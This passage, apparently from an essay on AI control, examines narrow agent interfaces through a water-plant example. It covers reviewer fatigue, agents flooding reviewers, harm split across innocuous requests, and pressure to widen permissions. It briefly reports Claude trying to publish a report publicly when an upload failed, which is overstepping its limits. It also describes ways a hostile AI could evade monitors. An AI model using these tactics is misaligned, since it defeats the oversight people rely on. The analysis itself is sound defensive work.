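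A narrow interface helps when reviewers would otherwise have too little information to judge a request. A request such as "Inspect pump 14" can't conceal a program, so an attentive reviewer has a fair chance of judging it. The interface doesn't help a reviewer who has stopped paying attention, and a queue of nearly identical requests may make inattention more likely.

Turan modelled what happens if reviewers do tire. In the simulation, a reviewer catches every dangerous action in the first *C* reviews, then becomes 2 percentage points less reliable with each further review, down to a minimum of 20%. With *C* = 25, sending all 125 actions to the reviewer let through 57% of the dangerous ones, while sending only the riskiest 64% of actions let through 42%. More review made the system less safe because reviewing harmless actions tired the reviewer, who then missed more of the dangerous ones.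 This result follows from the assumed fatigue curve, which Turan didn't fit to real people. However, the drop from 17% to 5% among Anthropic's testers is consistent with reviewers tiring.

A hostile agent could flood the reviewer with requests to tire them out. In the simulations in *Approve What, Exactly?*, this attack always succeeded when nothing limited the requests. Rate limits and a lockout after refusals cut the success rate to between 45% and 60% for most of the designs tested. The water company can set a stricter limit than most because it knows roughly how many valve requests an honest agent should make in a month.

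### Harm by accumulation

Suppose each flush at the water plant uses 200,000 litres and the gate allows one flush a day. Thirty flushes in a dry month use 6 million litres, although no request breaks the daily limit. The company can prevent this with a monthly cap, but only if it anticipates the problem.

Harm that builds up across different types of message is harder to foresee. miclchen gives the example of three Slack messages that are each innocuous but together reveal something confidential. A reviewer who judges each message separately would approve all three, and so would three reviewers on different shifts. An append-only log would preserve the evidence, but nobody would notice the connection unless they examined the messages together.

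Examining every combination of requests isn't feasible. A day's log of 1,000 requests contains 499,500 pairs, and even with only eight job codes, there are more than a billion possible sequences of ten requests. Programs can search for patterns described in advance, such as a rising total, repeated requests for the same pump, or a request that disables a safeguard shortly before one that needs it. A person or another AI model would have to look for other patterns.

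Sampling makes this problem worse. A reviewer who sees a random third of the requests has a 1/9 chance of seeing both halves of a harmful pair and a 1/27 chance of seeing all three parts of a harmful trio. Batching can help, as long as each batch groups requests by what they affect, not just by when they arrived.

The meta-agent in Agentic Redux can catch some cumulative harm before it happens, such as purchases that together exceed a budget. It also records which rule each rejected proposal would have broken, so an auditor could notice an agent that repeatedly tested its budget limit.

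According to the February version of GitHub's specification, request limits apply per run to keep the system simple, since separate runs don't have to coordinate. An overseer who wants the total across runs has to count requests somewhere else.

Several agents can also cause harm through their combined actions. The Australian Signals Directorate warns that scattered records of their decisions make it hard to determine which agent caused the harm, and recommends a single audit log for all exchanges between agents. It also describes an attacker who takes over a procurement agent's privileges, changes contracts and approves payments. Each log entry looks legitimate because the agent was allowed to take those actions, so an auditor would have to compare the payments with the original contracts to discover the fraud.

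### Pressure to widen the interface

People who use a narrow interface soon find useful things it can't do. A fitter at the water plant might want the agent to order gaskets, and an engineer might want it to adjust a pump's speed. Each request is reasonable, and somebody loses time if it's refused.

GitHub's specification widened in this way between April and September 2026, when GitHub added requests to merge pull requests, to approve automated jobs waiting for permission to run, and to create and update tasks in Linear, a separate project management service. The request to approve waiting jobs lets an agent's message replace a check that a person might otherwise make.

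GitHub also made request types safer as it added new ones. It removed unnecessary permissions from many types, turned some others off by default, and tightened the rules about which issues an agent may alter.

The number of request types that every implementation must support rose from four in February to seven in October. The three new types give the agent no new power over a project, since they only report that a tool was missing, that data was missing, or that the work is incomplete. These reports are useful to an honest overseer, but an untrusted AI could also use them to ask for a wider interface and exaggerate how much it needs one.

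Users also widen the interfaces themselves. By June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users of Claude Code had written a rule letting it run certain shell commands without asking, and that share was growing by about 5 percentage points every five weeks. Many of these rules allow any Python or Node program, which Anthropic considers practically equivalent to allowing any command. A quarter of interactive sessions start with permission requests turned off. One person interviewed by Salerno and colleagues complained that having to click something every ten seconds "defeats the point of being faster".

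Doubling the job list from eight codes to sixteen doubles the number of effects to review individually but quadruples the number of ordered pairs, from 64 to 256. A free-text "other" option would add even more to review.

The Australian Signals Directorate recommends increasing an agent's autonomy in stages and reducing it again after failures. That is good advice for an agent that might be incompetent, but months of good behaviour are weak evidence that an AI isn't hostile, because it could be waiting for a more powerful message type. The company should decide whether to add a message type mainly by considering the worst that the AI could do with it. It could also give each new type an expiry date, so that somebody has to argue for keeping it.

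### Which tasks suit a narrow interface

A task suits a narrow interface well if someone can undo its effects, it can wait for a check, and checking it takes much less effort than doing it.

| Task | Can someone undo it? | Can it wait? | Is it cheap to check? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordering a standard filter | Yes, by returning it | For days | Yes, against stock and service records |
| Arranging an internal meeting | Mostly | For hours | Yes, against calendars |
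| Proposing a software repair | Yes, until it runs on a live system | Usually overnight | Partly, with tests |
| Negotiating a price live | No, once the other side has heard the offer | For seconds or minutes | No |
| Responding to a burst pipe | Sometimes | For minutes | Partly, with sensors |
| Exploratory research | Usually, inside a sandbox | Yes, but the waits add up | Rarely, apart from formal proofs |

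"Reversible" needs some care. miclchen points out that a company can withdraw a job offer, but only at a considerable cost in trust.

In a live negotiation, each message depends on the reply to the last one. If a reviewer holds an offer for 20 minutes, the supplier may have left by the time it arrives. The agent may also treat a queued message as delivered and send a second one that refers to it. A person can negotiate while the agent only suggests prices, but then the person does much of the work.

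Delay does the most harm in incident response. If a burst pipe loses 1,000 litres a minute, it loses 20,000 litres during the average wait at 9 requests an hour, and 60,000 at 11. The company can reduce this loss by deciding on one safe response in advance, such as letting the agent shut a particular section of pipe immediately but requiring a person to reopen it. A hijacked agent could then cut off some customers' water for a while, so this works only if an unnecessary closure is much less harmful than a leak.

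Exploratory research fits narrow interfaces badly because nobody knows at the start which actions it will require, and each result changes what to do next. The waits for review also add up, as they do when people vote on LogAct's actions. Research that the agent can do entirely inside a sandbox fits better, since the agent can explore freely and then submit one result through the interface. Mathematics is particularly well suited to this because the agent can submit a formal proof.

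### The case for and against

The main argument for narrow interfaces is that they prevent harm without anyone having to recognise it. In one incident inside Anthropic, a report failed to upload to a company drive, and Claude tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. The auto mode classifier happened to stop it. An agent whose interface had no message type for publishing couldn't have tried. Classifiers and human reviewers become less reliable as AI becomes more capable or more deceptive, but this protection doesn't weaken.

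A narrow interface can also make an agent more useful than the realistic alternative, which may be an agent that can only read rather than one that can do anything. Many people won't let an agent send email at all, because one bad message could be very embarrassing. miclchen argues that they would be more willing if every message waited in a queue as a draft.

miclchen also considers how far review and reversibility add up. If monitoring catches a share *p* of harmful actions, and people can reverse a share *r* of all actions, it might seem that only (1 − *p*)(1 − *r*) of the harmful ones cause lasting damage. With *p* = 0.9 and *r* = 0.8, that is 2%. But a hostile AI would avoid the reversible actions. If it attempts only irreversible ones, 10% succeed, and more if it picks those the monitor is worst at catching. This supports removing irreversible actions from the interface completely,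 even if reviewers seem to be doing well.

The main argument against the pattern is that the work it suits is often not the work people want AI for. If someone can reduce a job to eight codes, ordinary software might do it with less risk. The Australian Signals Directorate advises organisations to consider simpler solutions for repetitive tasks before using agents. The water plant is a partial counterexample, because ordinary software could send the job codes but couldn't understand the shift notes. The argument still applies to a company that wants an AI to run its own experiments or manage a crisis.

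Narrow interfaces also put companies at a competitive disadvantage. Anthropic reports that business customers who adopted auto mode produce about 25% more pull requests. Those customers may differ from others, and more pull requests don't necessarily mean better software, but a manager who sees such a figure will find it hard to defend an interface that slows an agent down. If staff then give the agent their own passwords, the narrow channel no longer restricts it.

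A company can avoid some of this conflict by giving different agents different interfaces. The agent that requests valve openings could keep its eight job codes, while the one that helps programmers gets a shell. The programmers' agent must then have no access to the code or settings of the gate that checks valve requests, or it could widen the valve agent's interface without anyone's agreement.
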